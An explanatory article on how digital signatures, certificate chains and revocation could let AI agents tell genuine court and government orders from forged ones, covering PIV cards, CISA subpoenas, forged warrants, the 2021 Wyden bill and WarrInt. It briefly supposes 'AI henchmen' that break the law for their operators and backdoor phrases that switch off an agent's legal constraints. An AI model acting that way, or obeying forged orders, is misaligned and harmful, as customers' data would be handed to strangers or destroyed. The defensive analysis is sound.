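# Digital signatures and public-key infrastructure for authenticating government and court orders to AI

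## What a digital signature proves, and how certificates tie keys to officials

A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a document with a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check. Public-key infrastructure (PKI) is the set of authorities, certificates, rules and revocation services that let strangers rely on each other's public keys. Governments and courts use both to mark documents as their own, so they are an obvious candidate for telling real orders from forged ones.

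An AI agent that manages customer storage at a cloud company might receive a PDF by email bearing a court's crest, a case number and a judge's name. It orders the company to hand over or delete one customer's files within 24 hours, without telling the customer. Ignoring a genuine order would mean defying a court, while obeying a forged one would give the files to a stranger or destroy them. A forger can copy the crest, number and name from any earlier order.

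Several proposals would make AI answerable to law and institutions, not just to whoever gives the instructions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want AI agents in high-stakes government work to refuse instructions that break constitutional or criminal law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that helped the person in charge. The fuller article, *Law-Following AI*, proposes legal duties for the agents themselves, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats "legal alignment" as an emerging field of research. An agent can look up a statute, but an order to one company is a single document that somebody sends, so the agent can obey courts only if it can tell which documents come from them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan do not explain how it would do that. They do worry about backdoors, such as a secret phrase that switches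 off an agent's legal constraints. An agent that obeyed any text laid out like a court order would have much the same weakness, and the format of a court order is public. An agent that dismissed every order would also be a problem, because its operator could easily use it to evade an injunction.

### Hashing, signing and verifying

Signing usually starts with a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a fixed-size number called the message digest. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for federal agencies, relies on hash functions that are hard to defeat in two ways. It is infeasible to find a document that produces a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different documents with the same digest. The signer feeds the digest and the private key into a signing algorithm to produce the signature, which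 is sent with the document. The recipient hashes the document again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the new digest.

RSA, one of the three algorithms that NIST approves, does this with remainders. In a small example, the primes 3 and 11 are multiplied to get 33, and the public exponent is 3. The private exponent must be a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The number 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21. The public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is (33, 7). A toy hash can be made by numbering the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, adding up the values of the letters in the message, and keeping the remainder on division by 33.

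Suppose a judge wants to sign the one-word order KEEP:

1. Hash: 11 + 5 + 5 + 16 = 37, which leaves 4.
2. Sign with the private key: 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16 on division by 33. The signature is 16.
3. Verify with the public key: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4. The recipient's own hash of KEEP is also 4, so the signature verifies.

If somebody changes the order to DELETE but leaves the signature alone, the check fails, because the new hash, 51, leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 33, while the signature still yields 4. To pass, the forger needs a number whose cube leaves 18. The judge could use the private key to find that number, which is 6. In this toy example, anyone else could find it too, either by trying all the numbers below 33 or by splitting 33 into 3 × 11 and working out the private exponent. NIST therefore requires a modulus of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits,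 for which neither approach is practical on existing computers. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its standard to withstand a large quantum computer.

A worse fault of the toy hash is that KEEP and PEEK both hash to 4, because they contain the same letters. The judge's signature on an order to preserve the files is therefore also a valid signature on an order to look at them. To prevent this, a secure hash must make it practically impossible to find two documents with the same digest. The private key signs only the digest, so a signature on one document is valid for any other document with the same digest.

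According to NIST, a failed signature check shows only that the signature does not verify for the given data, key and format. It does not show whether the data are correct. A genuine order that a mail system re-encoded in transit will fail just as a forged one does.

A digital signature can verify even when the signer has lied about who they are. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message with it, and claim to be the President of the United States. The signature will verify because the check links the message to a key but not to the person who holds it. Identifying the signer requires something that ties the key to a person.

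### Certificates and the chain to a trust anchor

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or body. The organisation that issues and signs it is called a certificate authority (CA). The usual format is X.509, and *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies how to use it on the internet. A certificate contains the holder's name, the issuer's name, the public key, a serial number, and start and end dates. The CA signs all of this together. The holder's name can include an organisation, a unit within it, a surname and a title. A CA can therefore, in principle, describe the holder as a judge of a particular court, although the profile requires software to handle the organisation field and only recommends that it handle the title.

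Checking the judge's certificate means checking the CA's signature on it, which takes the CA's public key, which the recipient may not have. A second certificate, in which a higher authority vouches for the CA, can fill the gap, and so on upwards. The process stops at a trust anchor, a public key that the verifier accepts without further proof. For the order in the cloud company's inbox the path might run from a national root authority (the anchor), to the judiciary's CA, to the judge. Cooper and colleagues set four conditions for such a path:

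- the anchor issued the first certificate;
- the holder of each certificate is the issuer of the next;
- the last certificate is the one in question;
- every certificate was valid at the relevant time.

Each certificate also has a marking that shows whether its holder may issue certificates to others. If certificates lacked this marking, any clerk with a signing certificate could issue one in a judge's name.

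A trust anchor has to be chosen because it cannot be calculated. Cooper and colleagues call this choice "a matter of policy". The anchor can be the top CA in a national hierarchy, the CA that issued the verifier's own certificate, or some other authority. The verifier has to get the first copy of the anchor's key from outside the system, and an attacker who replaces a key in the verifier's list can make false certificates pass. A long list of anchors is hard to maintain, but a single anchor may confine the verifier to a closed community. The choice is especially important for an AI agent, because whoever fills in its list decides which courts and ministries can authenticate their orders to it.

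The anchor and the chain are also only as reliable as the people who run the CAs. If a CA issues a certificate in a judge's name to an impostor who shows a convincing letter, the impostor's signatures will verify as the judge's from then on. NIST describes a subtler attack on a CA that does not make applicants prove they hold the private key. A dishonest applicant can get their own name bound to someone else's public key, then claim to be the source of messages that the other person signed. The worst case is theft of a CA's own signing key. A thief who takes it unnoticed can issue bogus certificates, and bogus revocation lists to go with them. Once the theft is discovered, the remedy is to revoke every certificate issued to that CA, which cuts its users off from the users of other CAs.

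### Expiry and revocation

Certificates carry an end date because the CA promises to track their status only until then. The CA has to revoke a certificate before that date if the holder changes name or leaves the job, or if a thief gets hold of the private key.

The older method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a dated list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The CA signs it and publishes it at intervals, perhaps hourly, daily or weekly. Because the list is signed, even an untrusted server can distribute it. But a revocation doesn't appear until the next list is published. Suppose a court official leaves on Monday morning and the court reports it at once, but its CA publishes a new list only at midnight. Anyone who finds the official's signing card at noon can sign an order that will pass every check until the midnight list comes out.

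An online status check shortens that gap. The verifier asks a server about one certificate and gets an answer that reflects any revocation the CA has already accepted. The standard protocol is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Cooper and colleagues point out that the verifier has to trust the service that answers, whereas it doesn't need to trust the place that stores a CRL.

Neither method helps until someone notices the problem. A CRL entry can therefore carry an invalidity date, the date on which the key is known or suspected to have been compromised, which may be earlier than the revocation date. For example, an order that passed verification on Wednesday may be found on Friday to have been signed by someone who stole the key on Tuesday. If the verifier cannot obtain a suitable CRL, the check ends in a third result, "undetermined", and the recipient has to decide what to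 do with the order. Signatures that must be checked years later, after the certificate has expired, need trusted timestamps, which are covered in a separate section.

### Personal signatures, seals and lookalikes

Under NIST's definition, the owner of a key pair may be a person, an organisation, a device or a process, and the signature is computed the same way for each. A signature is Judge Smith's if the certificate names Judge Smith, but if it names the court, the signature is an electronic seal, which is a digital signature in the name of an organisation. A seal is better suited to documents that an office issues in bulk, and it remains usable when staff change. But it doesn't tell the recipient which person approved the document. Whether the right person made the decision then depends on who inside the court could use the sealing system, which outsiders can't see.

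Scanned images and typed names are also commonly called signatures or used in place of them. A scanned signature is a picture of ink that does not depend on the text above it, so anyone who has one signed letter can paste the image under another. A typed "/s/ Jane Smith" is even weaker evidence, because anyone can type it. Either may have full legal effect where a rule grants it, but the recipient cannot verify it by looking at the file.

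A login is harder to classify because it may involve strong cryptography. When a judge logs in to a court's system and clicks "issue", the system has good evidence that someone with the judge's credentials was there. But that evidence stays in the court's server logs, so a cloud company that receives the order as a PDF by email has to ask the court to confirm it. Anyone who receives a signed document can check it, no matter how many people have forwarded it.

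### The seven links from a valid signature to a binding order

When a PDF order names a judge and its digital signature verifies, the order binds the company only if several other claims are also true.

1. The data are unchanged since signing.
2. This key signed them.
3. The key was issued to X.
4. X controlled the key.
5. X meant to sign this document.
6. X holds the office.
7. The office has the power to make this order.

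A valid digital signature is about the strongest evidence possible that a particular key signed the data. A certificate supports the further claim that the key was issued to X, and how strongly it does so depends on how carefully the certificate authority (CA) checked X's identity.

Proof that someone possesses a private key does not rule out its use by others. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* lists the owner's possession of the private key and the owner's identity as two distinct assurances, and NIST requires a verifier to have both before accepting a signature as valid. The standard then concludes that the key's owner "really signed the message". That conclusion is too strong for authenticating orders, because the standard defines the owner as the entity *authorised* to use the key, and an unauthorised person can use it too, such as a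 thief, an assistant who knows the PIN, or the party that generated the key pair and kept a copy.

A valid signature does not prove that the signer intended to approve what the document says. A judge who approves a batch of forty documents without opening them produces forty valid signatures. A certificate does give some evidence of whether the signer holds the office. It can state the signer's title, and the certificate authority (CA) can revoke the certificate for reasons that include a change of affiliation or the withdrawal of a privilege. Accurate titles and timely revocation both depend on someone in the court informing the CA, and the title records only what the CA believed on the day it issued the certificate.

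Whether an office has the power to issue an order is a question of law. A family court judge with a valid certificate may deliberately and personally sign an order about servers abroad that no family court can make. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in the authority of AI agents, because current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. *Mandato* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap by putting the authority into a signed document, backed by the regulated European services behind qualified signatures, and offers a plan for evaluating the design. The same approach could work for courts and ministries, with a signed statement of what each may order, but whoever signs that statement must have the power to do so.

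Each uncertain link also lowers the chance that the whole chain holds. If the first two links are certain and each of the other five holds 95% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain holds about 77% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and real failures are not independent, since one stolen card can break both the control and intention links.

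## United States federal employees' signing cards

US federal agencies give their employees and contractors a smart card that opens office doors, logs the holder in to computers and signs documents. The civilian version is the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, and the military equivalent is the common access card. A presidential directive in August 2004 ordered a common standard for these credentials. The current version is FIPS 201-3, *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* (NIST, 2022). An agency would already have most of the equipment needed to send a company's AI agent an order that the agent could verify.

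### How an employee gets a card

An applicant must appear in person at least once, either at the issuing office or at a remote station where a trained operator follows the whole session by video. They bring two original identity documents, at least one of which must come from a list of stronger ones that includes passports, military ID cards and driving licences that meet federal rules. Trained staff examine the documents for signs of forgery. The agency also takes fingerprints and a photograph, and relies on a federal background investigation. NIST requires agencies to divide the work so that nobody can issue a card alone. Before releasing the card, the issuer compares the person collecting it with the fingerprints or photograph on record.

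These checks are good evidence that the key belongs to the person named on the card. The name may be an approved pseudonym, which an agency can put on the card of an employee who would otherwise face harm or harassment.

### The keys on the card

The card holds several private keys, and these four matter most:

| Key | Purpose | PIN | Where the key comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIV authentication key | Logging in | Once, to activate the card | Generated on the card |
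| Card authentication key | Showing a door reader that the card is genuine | Not needed | Generated on the card or imported |
| Digital signature key | Signing documents | At every signature | Generated on the card |
| Key management key | Setting up encryption | Once, to activate the card | Generated on the card or imported |

The signing key is required only for people who have a government email account when they get the card. The key never leaves the card, so the issuer has no copy and a thief can't extract one from the holder's laptop. This removes one way for someone else to sign as the holder.

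The card requires a PIN for each signature so that every signature is deliberate. If an official leaves a card in the reader, a passer-by may be able to use the open login session but can't sign an order without the PIN. The PIN has at least six digits, and the card locks after at most ten wrong attempts in a row.

The weak point is the computer the card is used with. The holder usually types the PIN on an ordinary keyboard, and NIST acknowledges that malicious code could capture it, but leaves protection against this to other guidance. The card has no screen and signs whatever digest the computer sends, so the holder has to trust the computer to send the digest of the document on display. Malware that has recorded the PIN could get a second document signed while the card is still in the reader, and the signature would be valid.

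### The federal PKI and its Bridge

The certificates on PIV cards come from certificate authorities in the federal PKI. The root authority, the Federal Common Policy CA, serves as the trust anchor for the issuers below it. The Treasury runs one issuer, and companies such as Entrust and WidePoint run others, all under a single rulebook called the Common Policy. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency, publishes the rulebook, and GSA's *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information* requires an independent audit of every issuer each year.

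A recipient outside the government first needs the root's public key. *Federal Common and Federal Bridge*, a page of download links for the federal PKI, tells people who download the root certificate to check its thumbprint, a hash of the file. An attacker who could replace the certificate on a website could probably also replace the thumbprint beside it, so the recipient should get the two by different routes.

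The Defense Department, the State Department and many contractors have their own PKIs with different roots. Ten such organisations would need 45 agreements to recognise each other directly, one for each pair, but only ten if they all connect to a central hub, the Federal Bridge. Before admitting an organisation, the Federal PKI Policy Authority works out which of the Bridge's assurance levels the organisation's own rules satisfy, checks that the organisation follows those rules, and signs a legal agreement with it. The Bridge then issues a cross-certificate, in which one CA vouches for another CA's key. GSA's *Federal Public Key Infrastructure (FPKI)* names the Federal PKI Management Authority as the operator of both the root and the Bridge.

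An assurance level indicates how firmly a certificate ties a key to a person, based on the identity checks, the protection of the private key and the security of the issuer. IdenTrust, a commercial issuer, lists the Bridge's five levels as Rudimentary, Basic, Medium, Medium Hardware and High. The level appears in the certificate as a policy identifier, a code that software can read. The signing certificate on a PIV card carries the code for the Common Policy's hardware level, which means the private key is in a physical device. The level does not indicate rank, so a cabinet secretary and a new clerk can have the same one.

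A valid path to the federal root does not show that the signer works for the government. The organisations due for audit include Exostar, IdenTrust and other private issuers, as well as three outside bridges that connect more organisations. According to GSA, the Bridge cross-certifies non-federal bodies for the benefit of the federal government, which needs to check its suppliers' signatures. An AI agent that obeyed any signature leading back to the federal root might therefore follow orders from a supplier's employee. It would have to check which CA issued the certificate and under which policy, and even then a PIV card might belong to a contractor.

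### A signed notice on its way to the Federal Register

Agencies can submit documents to the Federal Register, the daily journal of US agency rules and notices, through a web portal if the documents are digitally signed. The Office of the Federal Register's *Using this Web Portal* calls for a certificate that has at least medium assurance and is cross-certified by the Federal Bridge, and most PIV cards qualify.

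Suppose Maria Ortiz, a deputy administrator at an agency, has to sign a notice. The procedure, most of which comes from GSA's *Digitally Sign a Microsoft Word Document for Submission to OFR* (2018), runs like this:

1. Ortiz checks the typed signature block at the end of the notice. The name there has to match the name in her certificate, and the title has to be the one that gives her authority to sign.
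2. In Word she chooses to add a digital signature, selects her signing certificate, inserts the card and types her PIN.
3. Word computes the digest, the card signs it, and Word saves the signature in the file with her certificate.
4. Ortiz passes the file to a colleague with a portal account, who uploads it. The Office of the Federal Register does not require the signer to be the person who submits.
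5. The verifier's software checks the signature, the path to the root and the revocation status, which it looks up at web addresses given in the certificate.
6. The verifier compares the name in the certificate with the typed block.

If anybody edits the notice after step 3, Word removes the signature. When several agencies issue a rule together, their officials sign the same file in turn, and every typed signature block must be in place before the first official signs.

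Step 6 matters because Word can display a signature line in which the document's author can put any name, title and email address. GSA warns verifiers to look at the certificate itself. A person who reads only the page, or an AI agent that receives only the document's text, could easily miss a difference between the signature line and the certificate.

Another weakness is in step 3. GSA's instructions warn that Word uses an old hash function, SHA-1, by default. SHA-1 is no longer secure, so however strong the key on the card is, an attacker might make an official's signature fit a second document, as the judge's signature on KEEP also fitted PEEK.

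The Office also accepts signatures made with certificates that agencies buy from a commercial vendor and install on a computer, where the private key is easier to copy than on a card. Agencies can still send paper, with the file on a disk and a signed letter. The Office of the Federal Register's *2nd Annual PKI Conference* (2015) put digital submissions at an average of 49% of published documents so far that year. The signed file serves the agency and the Office, while the public reads the published text, whose authentication is a separate matter.

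### What the certificate contains and what it leaves out

From Ortiz's certificate a recipient can learn:

- her name, or her approved pseudonym;
- her agency;
- the assurance level, through the policy identifier;
- the uses that the issuer permits for the key, which for document signing should include "non-repudiation";
- the dates of validity and where to check for revocation.

A federal employee's signing card identifies her by name and agency but not by current post, so it needs no correction when she is promoted or moves to another division. Her access should end when she leaves, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not always end card access for staff who had left. The office could not measure the problem because the department's records were incomplete, according to Biometric Update's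 *NIST updates federal PIV standards to better align with FIPS 201*.

Ortiz's certificate also doesn't state what she is authorized to sign. Laws and executive orders determine what an agency may do, and the agency decides internally who may sign for it. If Ortiz may approve grants of up to $1 million and her colleague may approve grants of any amount, their certificates won't show the difference. A recipient would need the agency's delegation orders to see it, and most of those are ordinary documents that software can't check automatically.

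One kind of certificate does give an official's role. GSA's *Delegated Digital Signature Playbook* (2022, updated March 2026) describes a certificate for officials who can't sign Federal Register documents in person. It gives the official's title and name, as in "Secretary of the Treasury, Alexander Hamilton (OFR)", but another federal employee holds the key and signs with the official's approval. GSA calls this the only case in which the federal PKI lets one person sign on another's authority. The employee's identifier is in a separate field of the certificate, and most software displays only the main name, so a recipient who relies on the display will believe that the secretary signed personally. The employee's record of the approval stays inside the agency.

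This makes it hard to accept the claim in the Federal Register's *Classified National Security Information* (2022), a rule that requires digital signatures on electronically signed secrecy agreements. According to the rule, the PKI "ensures" that the named person made the signature and meant to make it. The PIN makes both likely when employees sign with their own cards, but neither is certain if the computer is infected or the PIN has been shared.

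### CISA's subpoenas

Congress has made a digital signature a condition of validity for one kind of government demand. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sometimes finds a vulnerable industrial control system on the internet and can't tell who owns it. Section 659 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, lets CISA's director subpoena the information needed to identify the owner, typically from the owner's internet provider. Congress added this power in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The current text still requires every such subpoena to carry "a cryptographic digital signature of an authorized representative of the Agency", or a comparable later technology, and provides that a subpoena without one "shall not be considered to be valid by the recipient".

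The second rule helps a recipient more than the first, because it lets them disregard an unsigned document. An AI agent could apply it without judging letterheads or tone.

An ordinary PIV certificate does not show whether its holder has the authority to issue a subpoena. CISA signs its subpoenas under the DHS PKI and addresses this gap in *Administrative Subpoena Signature Resources*, which lists hashes of authorised signers' certificates. Beside each hash is the period during which that person may sign subpoenas, which CISA keeps separate from the certificate's own validity period. In September 2025 the list had three entries, one of which covered only 26 April to 12 July 2021. If that person had signed a subpoena in August 2021 with a certificate that was still in force, the signature and the certificate's path to the DHS authority would both have been valid, even though the signer no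 longer had the power to issue the subpoena. A recipient could have discovered this only by checking the list, and only if the date on the subpoena was correct.

An internet provider's software could therefore carry out almost the whole check:

1. Verify the signature and the path to the DHS authority.
2. Look for the certificate on the revocation list.
3. Hash the signer's certificate and find the result on CISA's list.
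4. Check that the subpoena's date falls within the signer's period of authority.
5. Check that the demand stays within the statute, which allows at most 20 devices or systems and only four categories of subscriber information.

The fourth and fifth steps come closer to checking legal authority than anything in the certificate can. But a provider still can't tell whether CISA really failed to identify the owner by other means, or whether it consulted the Justice Department first, as CISA's *Subpoena Process* requires. An intruder who could edit the web page with the list could also add a signer.

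The larger limit is the rule's scope, because a forger who knows about it can impersonate a different agency. CISA itself has a second subpoena power, in section 681d of the same title of the U.S. Code, which requires signatures only on subpoenas issued electronically, so a paper subpoena under that section could be valid without one. Courts have no counterpart to either rule. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021), a bill that cited CISA's subpoenas as a model, included a finding that courts "have not kept pace".

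Ordinary instructions inside the government are further from this model. FIPS 201-3 requires a signing key on the card of every holder with a government email account, but the duty to use the key has to come from other rules, such as the Federal Register's submission rules. In early 2025, federal staff, a workforce that holds these cards, questioned the authenticity of government-wide personnel emails. It is unclear whether the emails were digitally signed. The doubts don't show that they were unsigned, because people may distrust a correctly signed email from an office that has never written to them before. A signature would have identified the sender, but recipients would still have had to ask whether that sender had the authority to instruct other agencies' staff.

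### Preparing for quantum computers

A large quantum computer could work out an official's private key from the public key in their certificate and sign orders in their name. NIST published its first standards for signatures designed to resist such an attack in August 2024. In July 2026, the web page for NIST's *FIPS 201-3 Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* still listed the 2022 text as the card standard. That text leaves the choice of algorithms to a companion document, SP 800-78, so NIST can add new algorithms without issuing a new card standard.

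A draft revision of NIST's companion document added stronger keys for authentication from 2031, with at least 128-bit security. At 128-bit security, the best known attack on an ordinary computer would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Longer keys of the existing types offer little protection against a quantum computer, so this change is not a move to post-quantum signatures.

Any move to post-quantum signatures will be slow because a card can stay valid for six years. One issued in December 2026 could still be signing documents in December 2032. The new cards also would not protect recipients until recipients stopped accepting the old root. If the root and the issuers kept their old keys, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an issuer's signature and create a new certificate in any official's name.

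## United States federal court orders

Federal courts do not normally put digital signatures on their orders, so an internet provider has no rule allowing it to disregard an unsigned one, as it may an unsigned CISA subpoena. The courts rely on a shared filing system, Case Management/Electronic Case Files (CM/ECF). Lawyers file documents in it, judges and clerks enter orders in it, and the public can read the unsealed ones through the PACER website for 10 cents a page. An entry in CM/ECF is good evidence that an order is genuine, but a company that receives a secret search warrant cannot see the entry.

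### How an order gets onto the docket

In a civil case, the party that wants an order often writes the first draft. The Central District of California's *Local Rules* (2020), which apply in the federal trial court for Los Angeles, require that party to file the draft as a PDF and email an editable copy to the judge's chambers. The judge can edit the draft before issuing the order. Under the same rules, an order that the court files without the judge's original signature has the same force as a signed paper copy. The signature on a genuine order may therefore be only a typed name or a pasted picture.

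Some orders exist only as docket entries, with no separate document. The Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-5* lets judges issue these "text-only" orders, and the Western District of Pennsylvania Bankruptcy Court's *Rule 5005-11 Court-Issued Documents* makes such entries official and binding. A court that wanted to sign every order would have to sign docket entries as well as PDFs.

When the court files an order, CM/ECF emails the lawyers in the case a notice with a link to the order and a code called an electronic document stamp. If someone changes or replaces the filed PDF, the system creates a new stamp. The Northern District of Illinois' *Verify a Document* describes a utility that compares the new stamp with the original. The user enters a case number and a document number but doesn't upload a file, so the utility checks the court's copy, not the PDF in a company's inbox. The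 Los Angeles rules provide for confirming the stamp with the clerk, a step that a digital signature would make unnecessary.

The same rules make the clerk's electronic copy the official record. John Greacen, of Greacen Associates, defended this approach in 2003 on a mailing list about electronic court filing, after another member worried that criminals would forge orders to get out of prison. He said that the system accepts orders only from the judge's chambers, and that police and prison staff should look up each order in the court's database and ignore printed or forwarded copies. He thought the only way around these safeguards was to bribe a member of the judge's staff.

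An AI agent that receives a public order could follow Greacen's advice. It would go to the court's website, using an address it already had rather than a link in the email, then find the case, download the order and compare it with the copy it received. If the texts match, the agent has good evidence that somebody with access to the court's system issued the order. If the judge later withdraws the order, the docket will show the withdrawal, but a signature on the old PDF would still verify.

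The agent would have to start this check itself, because the automatic notices go to those who have appeared in the case. A cloud company that is not a party gets its copy from whoever serves the order.

### Why a search warrant is different

Ukani, Greer and colleagues, in *WarrInt*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, trace how a federal search warrant reaches an online service. They interviewed current and former federal agents, prosecutors, magistrate judges, court clerks and compliance staff at several of the largest American providers. The usual route is this:

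1. A prosecutor fills in an application and a proposed warrant, with attachments that name the provider, the accounts and the data. An agent swears a statement explaining why the search should turn up evidence of a crime.
2. A magistrate judge questions the agent and signs, either in ink on a printout or by placing an image of a signature on the PDF.
3. A clerk assigns a case number, often adds a stamp or seal, and files the papers.
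4. The agent receives the warrant, commonly by email, and serves it on the provider through a web portal or by email, fax or post.
5. A paralegal or lawyer at the provider reviews it, typically in less than ten minutes, and the provider collects the data.

Clerks routinely alter signed warrants by adding a case number, which often does not exist until the judge has heard the matter. A warrant is binding without one, but agents prefer to serve the numbered version because they think providers will balk at anything that looks unusual. Ukani and colleagues found no warrants without a valid case number among those served on providers.

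Most warrants are also sealed (kept secret by court order or local rule), so they do not appear on the public docket, and clerks may not answer questions about them. The cloud company's agent cannot judge whether a warrant is genuine from its absence on PACER, because a genuine sealed warrant and a forged one would both be missing.

A judge's handwritten signature is not a reliable way to authenticate a warrant. When a judge issues a warrant remotely, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* allow the judge to direct the applicant to sign the judge's name on a duplicate, so a genuine warrant can carry the judge's name in someone else's handwriting.

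Large providers have responded by authenticating the sender. Google, Microsoft and Meta run their own portals for police requests, and Kodex runs one used by OpenAI, Yahoo, Discord and others. The United States has more than 1.2 million sworn officers and no central register of them, so each portal has its own ways of deciding who is genuine, such as recognising email domains like fbi.gov. A portal account is evidence that a police officer sent the file, but not that a judge approved it, and it is weak evidence even of the sender once a criminal has taken over an officer's email. In 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using compromised government accounts to send fake requests.

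### Forged orders

Ukani and colleagues recount that Verizon received a fraudulent search warrant in September 2023 and, in response, gave a stalker his victim's home address. They also cite an online "warrant/subpoena service" whose sellers offered to impersonate police for $100 to $250. To show how little skill forgery takes, they used ordinary PDF software to change the target account in a real warrant, leaving no visible trace.

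People have also forged civil orders to remove material from the internet. CyberScoop's *Wyden bill would require digital signatures for sensitive court orders* describes a 2019 CBS News investigation that examined thousands of removal requests to Google and found 60 documents with forged judges' signatures. Some came from restaurants that wanted to hide bad reviews, and two came from a child sex offender who wanted to hide information about the crimes. The 60 are a minimum, since CBS could count only the forgeries it recognised. Civil orders are usually public, so a docket search could probably have exposed many of these forgeries. It could not have exposed the fake order Verizon received, because courts keep orders of that kind secret.

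Insiders can forge orders too. A former New York prosecutor wiretapped a female colleague and a police detective she was romantically interested in. According to court papers quoted by CyberScoop, she cut judges' signatures out of copies of genuine documents, taped them onto orders she had written herself, and sent the forged orders to phone companies. Her position gave her access to real orders and made her requests look routine. A digital signature copied from one order to another in this way would fail verification.

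### The 2021 bill

The technology for digitally signed orders has been available since at least 2009. On 26 August that year John Facciola, a magistrate judge in Washington, digitally signed an order that a press release carried by Dark Reading (2009) called the first of its kind in US history. The release came from the companies that supplied the technology, so that claim deserves some caution. A specially trained notary had checked Facciola's identity, his private key was on a USB token that needed a PIN, and his certificate met the Federal Bridge's Medium Hardware level. Anyone with the free Adobe Reader could verify the signature. Facciola hoped that everyone who relied on electronic court documents would accept such signatures, but federal courts did not adopt the practice.

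Twelve years later, Senators Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse tried to make digital signatures on court orders compulsory with the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act. Their announcement, Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (2021), attributed most forged orders to people who copied and pasted judges' signatures. Yelp, whose reviews are a target of fake removal orders, endorsed the bill.

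The bill covered orders addressed to people outside the case, including wiretap orders, search warrants, orders to disclose stored messages, gag orders, domain seizures and orders to remove online content. The list of covered orders in the U.S. Senate text leaves out subpoenas, although they are among the most common demands that online services receive. NIST would have drafted open standards, and the courts' administrative office would have issued them. The deadlines ran as follows:

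| Deadline | Requirement | Latest date if Congress had enacted the bill on the day of its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years after enactment | Standards issued | July 2023 |
| 2 years after the standards | At least one district court in each circuit signs its covered orders | July 2025 |
| 4 years after the standards | Every federal court signs | July 2027 |
| 6 years after the standards | No federal court may issue an unsigned covered order | July 2029 |

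The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, could have delayed the final deadline by two years. Congress can't simply give state courts the same instruction, so the bill would have put pressure on them by denying unsigned state orders "full faith and credit", the duty of other states to honour them. State courts would also have had to certify that they had an up-to-date plan for lost or stolen keys.

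Providers would have had two reasons to enforce the rule. After the six-year deadline, nobody could have punished a company for ignoring an unsigned order, even for contempt of court. A provider that obeyed one would have lost several legal defences that normally protect companies when they hand over data or remove content in response to official demands. CISA's statute protects companies that ignore unsigned demands, but it does not remove legal defences from those that comply. Together, the two provisions would have given a provider's AI agent a clear instruction to refuse unsigned orders, regardless of how the document looked.

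Courts without the means to manage keys could have used a free signing service from GSA. The agency would have held the long-term keys, and anyone could have verified an order through a public website or programming interface. The service would have made signing much easier for a small county court, but it would also have given the executive branch control of courts' keys. Whoever controlled the service could, in principle, have signed orders in a court's name.

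The rules for outages raise a similar worry. If a court's signing system failed, the Attorney General could have certified that an order was authentic and had it served in person. The Justice Department usually requests federal search warrants, so this would have let it certify orders it had requested itself. If the systems of five or more courts failed, the Chief Justice could have waived the signature requirement for 30 days at a time.

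A valid signature under the bill also would not have shown that the judge had applied it, because any employee the court had authorised could have signed. This suits courts, where clerks handle the filing, but it would have made the signature closer to an electronic seal than to a judge's personal approval.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 29 July 2021, the day of its introduction, and took no further major action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

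### WarrInt's signed barcodes

Ukani and colleagues disagree with Wyden that forged orders are one of the easy problems in technology policy, because a signature over a whole document fails if a single byte changes, and the warrants they studied go through several changes. If the judge signs before the clerk adds a case number, adding the number breaks the signature. If the court signs last, printing, scanning or faxing the warrant still removes the signature, because it is data in the file and does not appear on paper. Some agents have filed screenshots of warrants, which also lose the signature.

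This objection applies more to current practice than to digital signatures. Facciola's order worked because everyone handled it as a file, and courts could require that for every order. But each of the 94 federal districts runs its own version of CM/ECF, with its own patches and upgrade schedule. Ukani and colleagues therefore designed WarrInt to work with the courts as they currently operate.

Their system signs the words on the page and where they appear, and prints the result on an extra page of dense barcodes. Suppose a judge approves a warrant for the account maria.lopez@example.com:

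1. When the clerk files the warrant, software reads each page by optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters, and records every word with its position.
2. The software signs this record with the judge's or the court's private key and prints the record, the signature and a certificate as barcodes on the last page.
3. A forger gets hold of the warrant and changes the account to the one he wants to read.
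4. The provider's software decodes the barcodes, checks the signature, reads the pages again and compares the two sets of words.
5. A red box appears around the account name. When the analyst points at it, the software displays the original address and the new one.

A forger can't update the barcodes to match an altered order without the private key. The barcodes survive printing and scanning, and they fit on one page even for a 16-page warrant, which would have needed up to five pages of ordinary QR codes.

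WarrInt marks differences with red boxes, and the analyst decides whether they matter. It does not judge the whole document valid or invalid. A stamp or handwritten note added after signing can also produce a red box. An AI agent in the analyst's place would have to make the same judgement, and a forger would then try to make a changed account look like a scanning error.

### What the tests found

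The researchers collected 257 sets of unsealed warrants and similar documents from PACER. They used 127 to develop the system and kept 130 for testing. Only two sets were already in the form a provider would have received. Most of the others only needed extra pages removed, but the researchers had to assemble 96 from several filings.

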